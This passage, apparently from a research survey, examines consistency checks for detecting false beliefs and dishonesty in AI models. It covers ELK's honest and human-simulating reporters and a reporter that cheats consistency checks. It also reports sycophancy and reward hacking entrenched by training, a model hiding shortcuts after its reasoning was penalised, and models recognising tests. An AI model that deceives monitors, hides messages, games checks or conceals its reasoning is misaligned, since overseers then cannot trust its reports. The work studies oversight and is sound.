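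How firmly a model holds a false claim also depends on where the claim came from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares three ways of getting a model to accept one. The simplest is to state it in the prompt. The second is to train the model on many false claims, with 200 to 500 documents for each. During this training, the relevant claim always appears in a marked part of the prompt, so the model learns to treat whatever appears there as true. The third is to train a separate model for each false claim, using 10,000 documents about that claim, which the researchers did for 25 claims.

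The marked prompt worked better than an ordinary prompt, but neither produced a belief that could withstand several rounds of pushback. Beliefs from direct training were stronger. A monitor that challenges answers in a copy of the conversation should therefore expose many false claims that came from an operator's instructions, but fewer that came from training.

Lie detection doesn't solve this problem. The trained liars described earlier said one thing and believed another, but a model that has fully absorbed a false claim has no hidden true belief to compare with the claim. The checker needs a point of comparison outside the model. If the developer has kept a version from before the training, asking both versions the same questions may show which beliefs changed, but not which version is right.

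### Making honesty the cheapest strategy

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is not trying to avoid detection. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider whether consistency checks during training could produce honest answers even from a system whose knowledge people can't check.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake scene. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because it predicts the resulting video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state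 and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can provide correct answers for training only in situations they understand. Two very different reporters would give those answers:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

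They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and those are the situations for which nobody has training answers.

A penalty for inconsistency could separate a reporter that says what the model believes from one that simulates a human viewer. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible on camera in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that describes tampering only when it is visible is probably simulating a human viewer. Each answer looks reasonable alone, so the problem can be found only by comparing them.

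The penalty might also increase the computation needed to lie. The human simulator deals with each situation separately. If training compares randomly chosen situations, a false answer has to fit the answers the reporter would give in all the others, because training could select any of them. Just 40 yes-or-no details produce about a trillion possible situations. The direct translator's answers fit together without extra computation because they all describe the same underlying world. Answering honestly might then take the least computation, so a training process that also penalised computation would favour it.

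Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question using a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have a much harder task, because neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. They generally can't find a false story that fits every pair of questions, even in exponential time, so honesty is their best policy for a much wider range of problems.

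Copies of a deployed model that answer in separate sessions are somewhat like the provers. They share the same training, much as the provers may agree on a plan in advance, but no copy has access to the questions put to the others. Giving the model a memory that carries over between sessions would remove this advantage for the checker.

### The algorithm and a worked example

An appendix to the report describes the penalty as a program:

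1. Choose a property that a person can describe in ordinary language, with a complete list of its possible values.
2. Have the predictor generate many situations, and ask the reporter for the value of the property in each one.
3. Count how often each value occurs, which gives a probability distribution.
4. Have a person score how implausible that distribution is.
5. Multiply the score by a constant (0.1 in the appendix) and add it to the penalty for wrong answers on ordinary training questions.

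The checker could choose properties at random in step 1, but Christiano and colleagues expect it to work better if it looks for the ones most likely to expose a problem.

In their worked example, some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This looks harmless to a person, but the predictor has learned that it helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe on camera about 50% of the time. A person would give each possibility a 1% chance and expect the diamond to look safe only about 2% of the time.

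The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor but explains them as a person would. About half of its videos show a safe diamond, and it attributes half of these to tampering and half to a successful defence. The table shows how often each reporter would give each answer if tampering and a successful defence are really independent.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if independent |
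|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

Tampering and real safety almost never occur together in the human simulator's answers, because a person who has found one explanation for the video doesn't need the other. Nothing in the vault would cause this pattern. A person can penalise it without understanding how anyone corrupted the camera.

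### A reporter that learns to look consistent

Christiano and colleagues then try to defeat their own proposal with a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers. It searches for groups of three properties where two would show a suspicious correlation whenever the third is present. It then changes its answers to cancel the correlation, without changing what it predicts the camera will show, and repeats this until the penalty is low enough.

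The step in deceiving the checks that takes the most compute is finding out where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the full predictor many times. But the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. In one illustration, the predictor is a trillion times as large as the human's model of the world, while a model only twice as large as the human's is enough to identify many of the human's errors. Even if the reporter ran this intermediate model thousands of times, deceiving the checks would take far less compute than translating the predictor honestly.

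They have considerable doubts about this counterexample. They call the cheating method a rough sketch, and say that evaluating it properly would require writing out both the checks and the cheating algorithm in full. They describe the general argument as "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may well give honest reporters a large advantage. They also point out that the cheating reporter would appear *more* consistent than the honest one, because people's understanding of the world contains systematic errors. These errors can produce odd correlations in honest answers, and a cheater can remove those correlations. They have "very little idea" whether this rules out the whole approach.

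Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. This is convincing, because six false combinations of the drug claims also pass the consistency check. The claim that cheating also takes few resources is weaker, because it depends on the sizes of hypothetical models and nobody can check it yet. A consistency check that only partly succeeds could still be useful. If honest translation is a convenient step in computing the best-looking answers, the reporter will at least contain it, and researchers might find a way to extract it.

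A later contest attracted 197 proposals for solving the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes consistency as a defence against hidden messages. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI system reconstruct the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could exploit this by hiding coded messages in its answers to questions that people can't judge. Requiring the answers to be consistent makes such a code much harder to use, because the reporter can no longer choose each answer freely.

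A consistency check cannot catch a false statement about a fact that no rule connects to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A checker can avoid such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, a model could also misstate many relevant facts, including whether any tampering took place, without contradicting itself.

Another proposal from the contest was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers between nearly identical situations. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond is safe, while a direct translator's ninth and tenth answers would be nearly the same. However, it is difficult to measure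 how similar two situations are. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, two very different situations can differ inside the network only by the word "not".

### The case for training models to be consistent

Developers could use consistency checks to train today's models as well as to monitor them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, argue that they should. Standard training scores each answer separately. If a model agrees with one user that a proof is correct and with another user that it is wrong, each reply may look reasonable, and only a comparison shows that the model is flattering both. They propose changing what training maximises to

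(usual training score) + λ × (average consistency score)

where the consistency score might be 0 for two answers that agree and −1 for two that don't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Their main practical argument is that judging whether two answers fit together is easier than writing the right answer. It also often requires no answer key, which matters because developers have already used most of the available text.

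Andrews suggests taking the consistency rules from existing theorems. De Finetti's theorem gives the rules for probabilities, and similar theorems from economics show exactly which patterns of choices some fixed set of preferences could explain. A developer can turn these rules into penalties that are zero only when the model's answers satisfy the rules.

Both papers warn against using consistency alone. Pres and colleagues expect that a model could reduce its contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, so they would also reward helpfulness and specific answers. Andrews notes that a perfectly rational model could have terrible beliefs and goals. He cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods and scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means perfectly consistent choices. People scored lower in comparable experiments, although the tests used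 only two goods and few budgets. GPT-3.5 is also the model that gave in most often when users repeated falsehoods, so a developer can learn very little from consistent budget choices about whether a model will hold on to true claims.

### What consistency training did in experiments

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that a model can easily become consistent but useless. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts. In some runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's probabilities, either for a claim and its negation or for the same claim in two question formats. In a second experiment, he also scored the model's probabilities against claims he knew to be true or false. The table compares runs with the same penalty strength.

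| Training | Incoherence on negations | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, penalty and scored probabilities | 0.0003 | 85% | 95% |

The average in the second row doesn't show that two of the four runs collapsed, with accuracy on chains of reasoning no better than chance. A consistency check would miss both forms of collapse that Dragonevskiy found. A model could give every claim a probability of 50%, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

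Scoring some probabilities against known facts mostly prevented this, but the successful version therefore still needed correct answers. Its settings also didn't carry over well to a larger model with seven billion parameters, where one run in four fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Dragonevskiy adds that his method does not correct ordinary factual errors.

Paleka and colleagues tried to enforce consistency without training. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes a related one, gets a forecast for each, and adjusts both just enough that a bettor could no longer make a guaranteed profit from them. If the original forecasts are 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, it answers about 45% for the event.

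One correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If three wordings of a question get forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70%, and the program reconciles each forecast with the next, the first becomes about 55% and the second about 65%, so they still disagree. The researchers therefore reapplied the correction to its own results, for up to four rounds in total. For negation, each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16.

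The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, most of all on negation, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become reliably more accurate. These were small tests with GPT-4o mini, an old model, and they changed the forecasts rather than the model behind them. Still, they give a direct reason not to judge a forecaster by the rules used to correct it.

Consistency training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to open models that researchers had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. The table shows how often the training reduced the bad behaviour.

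| Behaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad harmfulness after narrow training (emergent misalignment) | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces whatever is already consistent. Sycophantic replies follow a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to exploit the scoring vary a lot. A comparison with simpler training partly supports this explanation. When they trained models on the models' own most likely answers, without selecting for consistency, harmfulness and attempts to exploit the scoring also decreased, but sycophancy did not increase. Selecting for consistency may therefore contribute little to the benefits, but it seems to be what increases sycophancy.

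That growth was about 20 percentage points in Llama models that hadn't been trained as assistants and almost zero in those that had, so the problem may be small for finished products. Africa and Mani didn't test deception, but they expect deliberate deception to be coherent too. If they are right, consistency training could make a lie more stable and harder to find by searching for contradictions.

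Training can also resolve a conflict in the wrong direction. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that its statements about its own behaviour match what it does. If a model says it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies with one, training can either make it refuse or relax the stated rule to allow the request. The consistency score rises in both cases.

### When training targets the alarm

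Training on the evidence a monitor relies on can make that evidence misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning a penalty for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

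Penalising a model for contradictions carries the same risk. Once the checker has flagged the three drug claims, the model can avoid the penalty by correcting the false claim, dropping the warning about class C drugs, or making that warning too vague to conflict with anything. All three changes remove the contradiction, but only the correction protects patients. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported in November 2026, so consistent answers to a monitor's questions may be weaker evidence about the answers ordinary users get.

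Changing the checks makes them harder for a model to learn. Paleka and colleagues suggest training an adversary to write the consistency checks that a model is most likely to fail. Dragonevskiy built a simple version, a small network that chose which pairs of claims to bet on. Half of the available pairs were decoys with no logical connection. At first the network bet about half of its budget on genuine pairs, and it learned to bet 75% on them without labels showing which were genuine.

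Such an adversary can find new contradictions, but not false beliefs that contradict nothing. To find those, the developer has to look up some claims, including unflagged ones. If people check 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims and find them all correct, the error rate among unflagged claims is probably below 1%. A record of a million claims could still contain nearly 10,000 unflagged errors.
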